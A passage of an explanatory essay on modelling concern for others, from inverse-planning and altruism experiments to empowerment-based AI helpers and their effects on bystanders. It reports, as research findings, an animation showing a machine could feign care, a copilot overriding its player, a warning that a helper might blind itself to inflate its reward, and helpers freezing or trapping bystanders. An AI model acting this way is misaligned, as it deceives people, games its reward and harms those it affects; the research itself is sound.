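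Ullman and colleagues tested the model with short animations of a maze containing a flower and a tree. A small agent wanted to reach one of them, but about 40% of its moves failed. A large agent could push the small one or move a boulder, and its goal might be to reach the flower, reach the tree, help the small agent or hinder it. Twenty adults judged 96 clips, made by stopping each of 24 scenarios at four points. For comparison, the researchers fitted a second model that used only visual cues, such as distances and changes in distance.

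| Correlation with human judgements | Inverse planning | Visual cues |
|---|---|---|
| All goals | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| Flower | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Tree | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| Helping | 0.86 | 0.67 |
| Hindering | 0.81 | 0.66 |

The cue model did better at identifying which object the large agent wanted, but it often gave uncertain answers about whether the agent was helping or hindering. A push looks much the same in both cases, and whether it helps depends on where the small agent is trying to go. After the full animations, the inverse planning model's top answer matched people's in 23 of the 24 scenarios. The cue model also transferred badly, with a correlation of 0.42 with people's judgements when the researchers fitted it to scenarios without a boulder and tested it on those with one.

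The model's judgments differed from the viewers' when help was barely needed. In one scenario, the small agent was already next to its goal, and the large one nudged it before leaving for the tree. People took this as strong evidence of helping, but under the model it was not, because a helper would have saved the effort. Ullman and colleagues add that people often help others towards a goal that they will probably never reach, whereas their simulated helper acts only if there is some chance of success. In both cases people seem to value the attempt as well as the result, but the formula does not include the value of the attempt.

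Infants may make similar judgements. In *The mentalistic basis of core social cognition*, Hamlin, Ullman and colleagues (2013) combined experiments on 10-month-olds with a Bayesian model to test whether infants judge helpers by the mental states behind their actions.

If viewers infer concern from movement, an animator can choose movements that lead them to infer it. *Acting as Inverse Inverse Planning* (Chandra, Li and colleagues, 2023) does this for a scene with a robot and a walking cube of cheese in a kitchen. Its program searches for the sequence of moves that makes a simulated viewer most confident that the robot is helping. The simulated viewer is built on the model from *Help or Hinder*.

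Ninety-eight people watched the optimised animations, along with others in which a robot with the same goal simply acted efficiently. When the robot was meant to be helping, 73% of viewers recognised this in the optimised animations but only 6% in the others. For hindering, the figures were 62% and 29%. The efficient robot often had nothing to do because the cheese reached its destination by itself, so the robot looked indifferent.

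The same method can create a false impression. In another animation, the robot pushes the cheese to its goal, then keeps pushing until it traps the cheese against a wall. Chandra and colleagues designed it as a plot twist, but it also shows that a machine could use a model of its audience to look caring for as long as that was useful.

### Putting a number on concern

Psychologists often call the altruistic weight a welfare tradeoff ratio. *Why Motive Matters* explains how to measure it with a series of choices between money for yourself and $10 for a friend, where your own amount rises from $5 to $10 to $15. Someone who gives up the $5 but keeps the $10 has a ratio between 0.5 and 1. The paper argues that people estimate others' ratios towards themselves in a similar way, and value as associates those who place enough weight on their welfare.

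Such questions only place the ratio within a range, and it takes many of them to narrow it. *An accurate and efficient measure of welfare tradeoff ratios* (Qi, Vul and Powell, 2025) replaces them with a slider over a continuous range of payoffs, chosen so that each position is the best choice for exactly one ratio. Suppose position s gives Tom 10 − 5s² and his friend 5 + 10s. If Tom weights his friend's payoff by a, his total utility is highest at s = a, so if he stops at 0.3, his ratio is 0.3. A negative position means that he gives up some of his own payoff to make his friend worse off. The payoffs are curved because, if Tom were dividing 10 units, a linear weight would generally lead him to keep everything or give everything away.

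The slider method treats people's answers as their true preferences, but people don't always choose what they would prefer on reflection. Hutcherson, Bushong and Rangel (2015), in *A Neurocomputational Model of Altruistic Choice and Its Implications*, estimated weights while allowing for mistakes. They scanned the brains of 51 men, who each made 180 choices involving an anonymous partner. In each choice, a man could accept a proposal, such as $30 for himself and $90 for his partner, or take $50 each. Every proposal gave one of them more than $50 and the other less. At the end, one randomly chosen trial determined what both received.

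In their model, a chooser adds up noisy evidence until it reaches a limit:

$$E_t = E_{t-1} + w_{\text{self}}(\$_{\text{self}} - 50) + w_{\text{other}}(\$_{\text{other}} - 50) + \text{noise}$$

He accepts if the evidence reaches an upper limit first and refuses if it reaches a lower one. The limits move closer together over time, so he eventually decides. The average weights were 0.006 for himself and 0.001 for the partner, which suggests an altruistic weight of about 0.17. With those weights, the $30/$90 proposal adds 0.006 × (−20) + 0.001 × 40 = −0.08 to the evidence at each step. He will usually refuse, but the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, so a few random increases can make him accept.

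The men were generous in 21% of trials, with individual rates from 0% to 61%. Hutcherson and colleagues fitted the model to half of each man's choices and used it to predict the other half. Predicted and actual generosity correlated at 0.94. The model also predicted that generous choices would take longer than selfish ones (2.27 versus 2.07 seconds), and they did (2.30 versus 2.13). In the model, the delay arises because the evidence for a generous choice is usually weak. It doesn't require overcoming a selfish impulse, which is how some psychologists interpret such delays.

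Hutcherson and colleagues used a model of men's choices to estimate that 49% of generous choices were mistakes, compared with 10% of selfish ones. A man who mostly prefers money for himself has more chances to be generous by mistake than selfish by mistake. To test this account, the researchers reversed 40% of choices after the men had made them. A brain region whose activity reflects how good an outcome is responded more favourably to reversals of generous choices than of selfish ones. The difference was larger in men whose generous choices the model more often classed as mistakes. This fits the idea that the men were relieved to have their mistakes undone, although brain activity is only indirect evidence of relief.

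However, removing the noise would lower the rate of generous choices only from 21% to about 19%. Mistaken generous choices (about half of the 21%) make up roughly 10% of all choices, and mistaken selfish ones (a tenth of the 79%) make up about 8%, so they nearly cancel out. This estimate is rough because it multiplies averages across very different people. The model also counts any choice that its two weights don't predict as a mistake, even though someone who accepted a proposal out of a sense of fairness could be acting on a real preference. The model fitted choices better when its weights could depend on whether the man got more or less than his partner.

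People give much more weight to others' pain than to money for others. In *Harm to others outweighs harm to self in moral decision making*, Crockett, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues asked people to choose between different amounts of money for themselves and different numbers of painful electric shocks, which either they or an anonymous stranger would receive. Most people gave up more money to spare the stranger than to spare themselves. Someone who gives up 20 pence to spare herself a shock and 30 pence to spare a stranger one puts a weight of 1.5 on the stranger's pain, compared with 0.17 for money. According to Medical Xpress' *Most people would rather harm themselves than others for profit* (2014), the same people were much more selfish when they could donate money to charity.

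Other studies suggest that the shock experiment measures something besides concern about pain. In *Social redistribution of pain and money*, people divided shocks without earning anything from them, and only 15 of 47 took more than half themselves, whereas over half of Crockett's subjects put the stranger first. One explanation the paper offers is that people are specifically reluctant to profit from someone else's pain. *Oxytocin restores context-specific hyperaltruistic preference* supports this. The extra concern for the stranger disappeared when people were avoiding a loss instead of earning money, which wouldn't happen if they put a fixed weight on pain.

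### Is there a stable weight to find?

Some experiments suggest that people base these choices partly or entirely on something other than payoffs. The economist John List gave one player $10 and another $5, and let the first give the second up to $5. About 70% gave something, and $2.50 was the most common gift. He then added an option to take $1 from the other player. Only 20% took the dollar, but giving nothing became the most common choice. If people ranked outcomes only by payoffs, an option that most of them didn't use shouldn't change their preference between giving $2.50 and giving nothing. In another experiment, some players paid $1 to avoid playing the dictator game, although they would have given money if they had played.

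Wording also affects what people choose. Capraro and colleagues describe studies in which more people rejected an ultimatum offer when the option was labelled as rejecting the offer than when it was labelled as reducing the other player's payoff. Rates of cooperation also depended on whether a game was called the community game or the Wall Street game. Not all such effects are robust. Some experiments found that people gave more when the other player held the money at the start of the game, but several others did not.

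Capraro and Perc (2021), in *Mathematical foundations of moral preferences*, argue that people follow personal norms, their own standards of what is right in a situation. A simple formula for this is

$$V(\text{action}) = \text{own payoff} + m \times \text{rightness of the action}$$

Suppose m is 4, giving $2.50 has a rightness of 0.5, and keeping everything has a rightness of −0.5. In List's original game, giving is worth 7.5 + 2 = 9.5 and keeping everything is worth 10 − 2 = 8, so the player gives. Adding the option to take might make keeping everything look acceptable and raise its rightness to 0. Keeping everything is then worth 10, so the player stops giving. The economists Krupka and Weber found this kind of change when they paid people for correctly guessing how others would rate each action. People expected others to consider keeping the money much less inappropriate when taking was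 possible.

Those ratings concern what others approve of, but Capraro and Perc think private standards matter more. They cite an experiment in which advice about what others thought was right made players more generous only when their choices were public. In another, asking people beforehand what they personally thought was right made them give more and affected how they played a later prisoner's dilemma.

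The norm explanation is persuasive for List's result, but its formula can fit almost anything unless researchers separately measure what people think is right, as Krupka and Weber did. The explanation also doesn't rule out concern for others, since people may think it right to give because they think the other person's payoff matters. Infants who fetch a marker for a stranger are unlikely to be responding to how a task is worded, though Warneken and Tomasello acknowledge that parents may have encouraged them to help.

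Brain scans don't settle the question either. *The neurophysiological correlates of altruism*, a review of such studies, interprets activity in reward-related regions as consistent with warm glow. But Hutcherson and colleagues showed that their model could reproduce greater activity in one of these regions during generous choices without any special reward for giving, because those choices took longer.

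A better test is whether people who are generous in one task are also generous in others. Capraro and colleagues cite a large study by Chapman and others in which eight common measures of concern for others fell into three groups: giving, punishing and disliking inequality. The groups were virtually unrelated, which is hard to reconcile with a formula such as Fehr and Schmidt's that explains all three together. But the measures of giving were correlated with one another, so some people seem more generous than others across tasks.

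Concern for a particular person also predicts behaviour outside money games. *Interpersonal value regulates infection-risky social contact across 61 societies* asked each participant about their closest friend, an acquaintance, a stranger or an enemy. Their welfare tradeoff ratio towards that person helped predict how comfortable they were with contact that could spread infection, even among people describing the same kind of relationship. The paper calls its short measure of the ratio imperfect, which would make the link look weaker than it is.

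So differences in how much people care about others, and in how much each person cares about different people, seem more stable than the size of any weight. If a designer gave a helper the weight of 0.17 that Hutcherson and colleagues found, the helper would be copying how young men from one university community treated an anonymous partner's money. Crockett's experiment would suggest a weight above 1, and List's results suggest that either figure could change if participants had one more option.

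## Can a machine help by giving someone more options?

A helper that serves Ana's goals has to guess which room she wants before it can tell whether moving the box is worthwhile. It could instead look at what she is able to do. Moving the box lets her reach three rooms instead of two, whichever one she wants. Researchers who take this approach usually measure a person's ability with a quantity called empowerment.

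### Rooms as messages

In *Empowerment* (2005), Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed a single quantity, also called empowerment, that could guide any animal or robot. They observed that sugar gives a bacterium more options, as status does for a chimpanzee and money does for a person. Othello players had similarly learned to value positions that left them many moves. But counting actions is too crude a measure of options, because two actions can have the same result and one action can have several possible results.

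Klyubin and colleagues therefore turned to information theory, which studies how much of a message gets through a noisy line. They treat an agent's actions as the message sent and the state it later perceives as the message received. Suppose an observer sees which room Ana ends up in and tries to work out which action she took. The mutual information between action and state is how much, on average, he learns about her action from seeing the room. It is measured in bits, and one bit is enough to settle a question with two equally likely answers.

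$$I(A; S') = H(S') - H(S' \mid A), \qquad \text{empowerment} = \max_{p(A)} I(A; S')$$

A is an action or a sequence of actions, S′ is the state afterwards, and H is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. H(S′) is the uncertainty about where Ana will end up, and H(S′ | A) is the uncertainty that remains once we know what she did. The maximum is taken over all ways of assigning probabilities to her available actions. Information theorists call this maximum the channel capacity.

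While the box blocks the garden, Ana can go to the kitchen or the study (leaving out staying in the hall). If she chose each half the time, an observer could tell her choice from the room she ended up in, so her empowerment is 1 bit. With the box gone, she can go to any of three rooms, and her empowerment is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. The push therefore adds about 0.58 bits, whether she wants the garden, wants the kitchen or hasn't decided.

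Each extra room adds less empowerment than the one before. A second room adds 1 bit, but a 101st adds only 0.014. Empowerment also depends on how reliably Ana can reach the room she chooses. If the hall is dark and she enters the wrong one of two rooms one time in ten, her empowerment falls from 1 bit to 0.53. If she enters the wrong one half the time, it falls to zero, although she still visits both rooms. So the helper could raise her empowerment by switching on a light as well as by opening a door.

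The calculation doesn't include whether control is useful. Klyubin and colleagues imagine an agent that lives in complete darkness but can produce a flash and see it. The flash counts as control over the world even if it does the agent no good.

### Help without a guess

A designer can add Ana's empowerment to the helper's payoff, with an exchange rate c for each bit:

$$V_{\text{helper}} = u_{\text{helper}} + c \times \text{empowerment}_{\text{Ana}}$$

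Pushing the box loses the helper 1 and gives Ana 0.58 bits, so it should push if c is above 1.71. The calculation doesn't need a probability for each room or an assumption about how rational Ana is, so the helper can't become 99.6% sure of the wrong room, as it did when she mixed up two doors. Unlike Alice's assistant, it gains nothing by changing what Ana wants, because channel capacity doesn't depend on her goals. Ana still picks the room and walks there herself.

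The drawback is that the helper ignores evidence it could have used. With c at 2, it pushes the box even while Ana is walking into the kitchen, and with c at 1.5, it leaves the box where it is even while she is tugging at it.

Salge and Polani (2017), in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, suggested the measure as a guide for robots. Isaac Asimov's fictional laws tell a robot not to harm people, to obey them and to protect itself. Following them requires understanding words such as "harm", whose meaning lawyers still argue about, and Asimov's own robots keep finding loopholes. Salge and Polani replace the words with measurements. A robot protects itself by maintaining its own empowerment and protects a person by maintaining hers, since an injured or trapped person can do less. For obedience, they measure how much the person's actions influence the robot.

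They present this as a guide that comes second to the robot's main job, and they don't claim it is a complete ethics. They also cite an experiment on control tasks in which people found low empowerment frustrating and performed better when they had more.

### Clearing the path

In *AvE* (assistance via empowerment), Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) trained helpers this way and tested one with real users. Their helper learns from its ordinary reward, which covers general matters such as avoiding collisions, plus a constant times the person's empowerment. They describe a person whose way down a hallway is blocked by heavy objects. A robot could carry her to the end or move the objects so that she can walk, and AvE is meant to produce the second kind of help. The robot should also add only options that are new and usable. In another example, it controls four doors, but one is too small for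 the person and two lead to the same place, so it needs to open only two.

In Du and colleagues' first test, heavy blocks trapped a simulated person on a grid, and the helper could move the blocks. The helper estimated empowerment by simulating 1,000 random sequences of moves and taking the logarithm of the number of different outcomes. For comparison, they built helpers that inferred the person's goal from a list of candidates. The table gives the share of trials in which the person reached the goal and the average number of steps in those trials.

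| Helper | Person trapped in a corner | Person trapped in the centre |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the goal | 100%, 4.1 steps | 100%, 1.9 steps |
| Infers it from two candidates, one correct | 100%, 4.4 steps | 100%, 2.6 steps |
| Infers it from two candidates, both wrong | 92%, 4.5 steps | 55%, 3.3 steps |
| Infers it, with every square a candidate | 90%, 4.4 steps | 50%, 2.3 steps |
| Increases empowerment | 100%, 5.2 steps | 100%, 4.8 steps |

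Inferring the goal was the better method when the list of possible goals was short and correct. Otherwise the helper sometimes pushed a block onto the square the person wanted. The person then waited beside it, which gave the helper no new evidence, so nothing changed until the trial ran out of time. Du and colleagues point out that an empowerment helper would move that block away, and suggest combining the two methods.

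Computing empowerment takes too long for a helper that must react immediately. Du and colleagues therefore used a proxy, which runs a few random simulations from the current state and measures how widely the final positions spread. In the grid, a helper using this proxy succeeded 99% of the time and took 8.8 steps, compared with 100% and 6.7 steps for a helper using the better estimate.

Twenty people then played Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player fires thrusters to land a craft between two flags. A software copilot could override poor inputs. It couldn't see the flags but was rewarded for landing between them, and one version also received a small bonus for the spread of possible positions. People landed successfully 17% of the time with the ordinary copilot and 33% with the version that received the bonus. The study doesn't test whether the empowerment bonus would be enough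 by itself, because both versions were also rewarded for landing.

The copilot with the bonus learned to slow and steady the craft without being told to. Players said the copilot made parts of the task easier. They also rated their control over the craft higher (4.7 out of 7, against 3.6), but the difference was no longer significant once Du and colleagues corrected for the number of questions they had asked. When the bonus was too large, the copilot overrode the player and hovered, presumably because a craft in the air can still reach many positions, while landing ends the game.

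### Watching the other agent

AvE needs a simulator of the world and a list of the person's possible actions. Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021), in *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, wanted a helper that could learn from observation alone. They argue for giving others more options because agents with very different goals tend to need the same things along the way, such as resources and survival, and being able to reach many states covers most of those needs. They admit that this holds for most goals but not all.

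They tried three measures of another agent's choice. Discrete choice is the number of states it can reach within n steps. Entropic choice is the entropy of its state after n steps, given how it behaves. Immediate choice is the entropy of its next action. Entropic choice is the H(S′) term in the formula for empowerment, with nothing subtracted from it, so it equals the mutual information when each action has only one possible result. In the dark hall, where Ana lands in either room at random whatever she does, she has 1 bit of entropic choice and no empowerment. A helper rewarded for entropic choice could therefore increase its reward by making her world less predictable.

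In one grid test, an agent called the leader wanted an apple behind a door, which stayed open only while the helper stood on a switch. The helper learned to stand there if it looked far enough ahead and gave enough weight to later steps, but not if it looked only one step ahead. AvE opened the door when it looked 3 steps ahead, but not when it looked 1 or 12 steps ahead.

In another test, the door was open and the apple lay at the end of a passage with no other exit. Some helpers that planned only for the near future stood in the entrance and kept the leader out, because a dead end offers few options. Helpers that looked further ahead and valued later steps stayed out of the way, but AvE blocked the entrance whether it looked 3 or 12 steps ahead. A helper that measures only options cannot take into account that the leader wanted to enter the dead end, as Ana may want to shut herself in the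 study. Franzmeyer and colleagues treat the blocking as a matter of choosing the right settings.

Franzmeyer and colleagues used immediate choice in larger games. In one, two agents had to stand on different sides of an apple to collect it, and the helper brought the leader nearly as much reward as a helper trained on the leader's reward. In a game of tag, three helpers learned to shield the leader from its pursuers, and the pursuers caught the leader less often than when the helpers were trained on the leader's reward. The researchers suggest that the helpers learned faster because the measure of choice changed at every moment, while the leader's reward changed only when a pursuer caught it. In both games they computed the measure directly from the leader's policy, so neither game tests learning from observation.

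Immediate choice is an odd goal to have for someone because it can be higher when she doesn't know what she wants. In the hall, when Ana wants the garden and steps the right way with probability 0.8, the entropy of her next step is 0.92 bits. If she had no idea what she wanted and stepped at random, it would be 1.58 bits. The measure worked in these games because a leader with few good moves was usually waiting for a partner or running out of escape routes, but a person may have only one good move because she has made up her mind.

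### What she could do and what she does

Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, object that a helper which opens up all states needn't help people reach the ones they want. They replace the maximum in the definition of empowerment with the actions the person actually tends to take, and call the result effective empowerment:

$$\mathcal{E} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, I(a_t; s^+ \mid s_t)\Big]$$

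Here a_t is the person's action at time t, s⁺ is the state at some random later time, and γ, a number below 1, makes later moments count for less.

Suppose Ana goes into the garden one evening in ten and otherwise splits her time between the kitchen and the study. Her room carries 1 bit while the box is there and 1.37 bits once it is gone. The push now adds 0.37 bits instead of 0.58, and it would add nothing if she never went into the garden. So the helper uses evidence about what she likes, although it never identifies a goal. It can also have the problem of adapted preferences. If Ana stopped thinking about the garden because the box has been there for years, her habits give the helper little reason to move it.

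This measure has difficulty with very predictable people. If Ana went into the garden every evening without fail, her effective empowerment would be zero whether the door was open or blocked, because an observer learns nothing from a choice he could already foresee. The measure also restores the helper's reason to influence her, since the helper would score higher if she became less predictable.

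This quantity can't be computed directly in a complicated world, so Myers and colleagues estimate it with an algorithm called ESR (empowerment via successor representations). ESR trains two predictors of future states, only one of which receives the person's current action as input. Both learn by identifying which state in a batch actually followed. The helper's reward is the first predictor's score for the state that occurs minus the second's. Suppose all three rooms are open, Ana has no favourite, and she sets off for the garden. The first predictor gives the garden a probability close to 1 and the second gives it 1/3, so the reward is about log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. With only two rooms open, it would be about 1 bit. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm then trains the helper on this reward.

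Myers and colleagues also prove a link between effective empowerment and what people want:

$$\sqrt{\mathcal{E}} \le \frac{\beta}{e}\,\mathcal{J}$$

𝒥 is the person's average reward across everything she might want, and β is the rationality parameter from the softmax rule. High effective empowerment therefore guarantees a minimum average reward. The proof assumes that γ is close enough to 1, that she chooses by the softmax rule, that she is as likely to want any state as any other, and that she can eventually reach every state. The third condition is far from true of people, whose wishes cluster. Even when all the conditions hold, the guarantee covers only the average over everything Ana might want, so a helper could raise the minimum and still leave her worse off given what she actually wants.

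The researchers repeated the grid test with 2, 5, 7 and 10 blocks. With 2 blocks, ESR and AvE ended up about equal, though ESR learned more slowly. On the harder versions, ESR did much better, and AvE did worse than a helper that moved at random. They then used Overcooked, a game in which two players cook together, with a simulated cook that had learned by imitation. The table shows each helper's average score in each kitchen, including a helper that first infers the cook's reward.

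| Kitchen | ESR | Infers the reward | AvE | Acts at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

ESR did best in every kitchen, but the other two trained helpers are weak baselines, since acting at random nearly matched or beat both of them in each one. In one game, the ESR helper waited for the cook to put an onion into an empty pot and then added another, although a second pot was nearly full. It followed the cook's lead, whereas a helper that aimed only to finish dishes might have gone to the fuller pot.

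No real person took part. The method also requires observing each of the person's actions. Myers and colleagues warn that a helper able to restrict its own observations might raise its reward by doing so, without helping anyone.

### Finishing the predictable part

Programmers often use assistants that suggest the next piece of code as they type. These can be irritating when they write too much, because the programmer accepts a long block and then has to find and fix the part that assumed the wrong thing. Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, use empowerment to decide where a suggestion should stop. Their method, called Empower, starts from code that someone has already written, cuts it at a random point, and asks a language model how likely each continuation of the real code was. The training example for the assistant is the longest continuation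 that satisfies

$$-\log_2 P(\text{continuation} \mid \text{code so far}) < \eta$$

The designer chooses the threshold η. If η is 0.32, the whole continuation must have a probability above 0.8. Suppose the next four tokens (words or pieces of words) had probabilities of 0.98, 0.95, 0.9 and 0.7. The first three together have a probability of 0.84 and all four have a probability of 0.59, so the assistant learns to write three and stop.

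Empowerment here is the mutual information between what the programmer types next and the code that follows, which can't exceed the entropy of what she types next. If that text is easy to predict, typing it gives her almost no control over the program, so the assistant may as well type it for her. She then gets sooner to the point where her choice makes a difference. But text can be hard to predict without mattering. A variable's name is hard to predict and usually changes nothing, yet the assistant will still stop and leave it to her. Ellis and colleagues call their estimate of the entropy rough, since it uses a single sample.

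In the simulated tests, one language model played the programmer and another assisted. The programmer could accept or reject each suggestion, and then added a little code of its own. The model that played the programmer also wrote the code used for training. On 554 competition problems, Ellis and colleagues compared Empower with untrained assistants and with assistants trained to write continuations of fixed or random lengths. The table shows the share of problems solved.

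| Assistant model | Programmer: Gemma 27B, Empower | Gemma 27B, best alternative | Programmer: Llama 70B, Empower | Llama 70B, best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 17.6% | 7.0% | 28.2% | 17.0% |
| Qwen 8B | 17.8% | 10.1% | 21.8% | 19.8% |
| Qwen 14B | 17.0% | 10.1% | 24.9% | 17.4% |

Empower beat the best alternative in every pairing, by margins ranging from 10% to about 150%. The paper's abstract reports an average gain of 192% over one trained baseline, but in the detailed results that number fits only the Llama 8B assistant working with the Llama 70B programmer. The alternatives didn't include a programmer working alone, so the results don't show how much any of the assistants helped.

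How often suggestions were accepted was a poor guide to their usefulness. The Llama 70B programmer accepted more of the suggestions from untrained assistants limited to 10 tokens than from Empower, but it solved fewer problems with the untrained assistants.

Eighteen people then each worked on one of two programming problems. After trying the problem alone, each used Empower and an untrained assistant limited to 20 tokens, in random order and without knowing which was which.

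| | Empower | Untrained, 20 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions per person | 208 | 333 |
| Characters per suggestion | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.1% | 6.2% |
| Characters later deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.6 | 12.9 |

Fourteen of the 18 participants said they would rather use Empower, and 17 said they had to delete its work less often. Eleven found its suggestions more relevant, but that could easily be chance. The study measured what people liked and kept, but doesn't report whether they solved more problems.

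The assistant was also much bolder than the one in the simulations. In a pilot study, people tended to prefer η at 4, which allows continuations with a probability as low as one in sixteen. Twenty tokens with a probability of 0.87 each would narrowly fail that test, so a suggestion can be fairly predictable token by token but unlikely as a whole. Ellis and colleagues expect the method to work for writing and for operating software, but they tested it only on short programming puzzles.

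### Looking first, and knowing the door is open

The original definition of empowerment has Ana choose a whole sequence of actions before she starts. Suppose the hall has two lifts, and chance decides each evening which goes to the kitchen and which to the study. A sign shows where each one goes. If Ana had to choose a lift before reading the sign, she would have no control over where she ended up, so her empowerment would be 0 bits. If she can read it first, she has 1 bit. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) uses a version of empowerment that lets each action depend on what the person has observed so far, because people watch what happens as they act.

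It measures the total over a fixed stretch of time, so it can be compared with the number of goals a person might have. If she has N equally likely goals, identifying hers takes log₂ N bits. Ana's three rooms take 1.58 bits, and with the box in place she has only 1 bit. The paper notes that channel capacity strictly describes many repeated uses of a channel. The 0.53 bits in the dark hall therefore describe a long run of evenings, while on any single evening Ana cares about her nine-in-ten chance of reaching the room she picked.

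Channel capacity also counts the garden as open when Ana hasn't noticed that the box is gone. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* uses a model of how people act given each goal they might have, which can include what they know about the machine's actions and what they expect others to do. A door she believes is blocked would then add little to her power. Sharma and colleagues use the term more broadly when they call for chatbots that support human empowerment, because they are concerned about people whose beliefs and values a conversation has distorted. Someone who wrongly believes that the garden is flooded still has a channel capacity of 1.58 bits, but gets no more use out of the garden than when the box blocked the door.

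All these methods assist one person, and as the title of *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) indicates, giving that person more options may leave a bystander with fewer.

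## Whose options should grow, and are more options always better?

Suppose the helper can push the box to only one place, against the door of a small office where Ben is working. Ben can currently stay in the office or come out into the hall, so he has 1 bit of empowerment. If the helper pushes the box, Ana can reach the garden, and her empowerment rises from 1 bit to 1.58 bits. But Ben can't get out, so his empowerment falls to 0. A helper rewarded only for Ana's options would push the box.

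### Measuring what a bystander loses

*When Assisting One Disempowers Another* defines this kind of harm by comparing two helpers. Let J be a bystander's effective empowerment added up over an episode, with later moments counting for a little less. The bystander's loss is

$$D = J(\text{reference helper}) - J(\text{trained helper})$$

and the trained helper disempowers the bystander if D is above zero. Both helpers act in the same place among the same people, so any difference comes from the helper. If Ben would have had 1 bit throughout with the reference helper and has none with the trained one, he loses 1 bit at every moment.

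The measure also captures losses that a list of reachable places would miss. If Ben uses a wheelchair and a helper alone decides when to wheel him between the office and the hall, he still visits both but has no empowerment.

The paper proves a condition under which a trained helper must disempower a bystander. It considers actions that, compared with what the reference helper would do, raise the user's present and future empowerment and lower the bystander's by at least some minimum. If the trained helper takes such actions more often than the reference helper, and the resulting losses exceed anything the bystander gains from the helper's other behaviour, the bystander ends up less empowered. For example, four extra actions that each reduce Ben's empowerment by at least 0.5 bits reduce it by at least 2 bits in total. If he gains at most 1 bit from the helper's other behaviour, he loses at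 least 1 bit overall. The theorem follows almost directly from its assumptions, which include a limit on those gains, and it doesn't show how often helpers make such trades.

### Helpers on small grids

To find out, the researchers built a set of simulated worlds called Disempower-Grid. Each is a 5×5 grid with walls and boxes. A user and a bystander each head for a goal square, score a point for reaching it, and then get a new random goal. A program generated 100 layouts for each of four kinds of helper, placing boxes next to the user's starting square so that the user needed help.

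The researchers trained some helpers to increase the user's effective empowerment and others to get the user to its goal. They call the second method goal inference, but helpers trained this way could see the user's goal, so wrong guesses can't explain their results. The table shows the share of layouts in which the bystander had less empowerment than with a helper that acted at random.

| What the helper can do | Trained to empower the user | Trained on the user's goal |
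|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The standard errors are between 2 and 5 percentage points. The two kinds of training didn't differ significantly in the first two rows, but they did in the last two.

In the last row, the helper could freeze the bystander for three steps at any time. The researchers suggest that a helper trained on the user's goal treats the bystander's movements as interference, which freezing removes. In the runs they examined, this helper repeatedly froze the bystander when it tried to move near the user. The empowering helper had less reason to freeze the bystander because the program estimated its reward by simulating three steps ahead and assuming that everyone else would move at random, so the estimate already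 allowed for a wandering bystander. If this explanation is right, the lower rate of 27% comes from a simplification in the estimate, not from concern for the bystander. A program that predicted the bystander's movements accurately might give the empowering helper a reason to freeze the bystander too.

Other harms were less direct. A helper that could push boxes but not pull them moved some towards the bystander's goal, then stood on the goal square for the rest of the episode. Another left the bystander trapped in a corner because the user's goal never appeared there. More capable helpers sometimes did less harm. Among the empowering helpers, the rate fell from 56% to 31% when they could move any box from anywhere. The researchers suspect that these helpers got in the bystander's way less often because they had more ways to help the user.

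Leaving the bystander trapped counts as disempowerment because the reference is a helper that acts at random, which sometimes moves the trapping box by accident. It wouldn't count if the reference were a helper that did nothing. The definition also counts any loss, however small. If training had made a helper equally likely to raise or lower the bystander's empowerment, the rate would be about 50%. So the 96% rate means that helping the user usually harmed the bystander, while the rates below 50% mean only that it sometimes did.

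The simulated people always planned their routes the same way and never adapted to a helper that kept blocking them. The grids were tiny, and the empowerment estimates looked only three steps ahead. The experiments therefore show that this side effect can occur unintentionally, but not how common it would be in a home or office.

### Adding Ben's options to Ana's

One remedy is to reward the helper for the sum of the two people's empowerment. The researchers tried this on 110 layouts in which each agent had to pick up a key before entering its goal. A helper trained only to empower the user had disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. In 52% of those layouts, the helper trained on the sum increased the bystander's empowerment, and in the rest it made no significant difference. The bystander also collected more reward, but the user collected significantly less.

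The researchers point out that the method doesn't determine how much weight each person should get, and they used equal weights. With several bystanders, the helper would also have to know what actions each could take, which may be unrealistic.

In the hall, pushing the box lowers the sum from 2 bits to 1.58, so the helper leaves the box alone and Ben keeps his options. But suppose Ana lives in a large house, and moving the box opens a wing that takes her from 8 rooms to 32. Her empowerment rises from 3 bits to 5, while Ben's again falls from 1 to 0. The sum rises from 4 to 5, so the helper shuts Ben in to give Ana more rooms, even though she already had plenty.

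### A total that protects the weakest

*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) presents an objective that gives the most weight to losses to the least powerful. Their August 2026 paper, *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, derives a revised version from axioms, which are conditions that any reasonable measure should arguably meet.

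The objective starts from a list of goals that a person might have, without guessing which of them she does have. For each goal g, her capability C is the probability that she would attain it if she pursued it, reduced a little for every step it takes:

$$C(s,g) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } g \text{ already holds in state } s \\ 0 & \text{if it doesn't and nothing more can happen} \\ \gamma_h\, \mathbb{E}[\,C(s',g)\,] & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

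Here s′ is the next state and γ_h is a number below 1. The average relies on the paper's model of how people with each goal behave, which allows for people making mistakes. C must satisfy six axioms, such as that capability is zero exactly when the goal is out of reach. Together they require only that C be some increasing function of an average over next states, so the simple discounted probability is a pragmatic choice.

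A person's individual power, I, combines her capabilities for all the goals:

$$I = \log_2 \sum_g C(s,g)^{\zeta}$$

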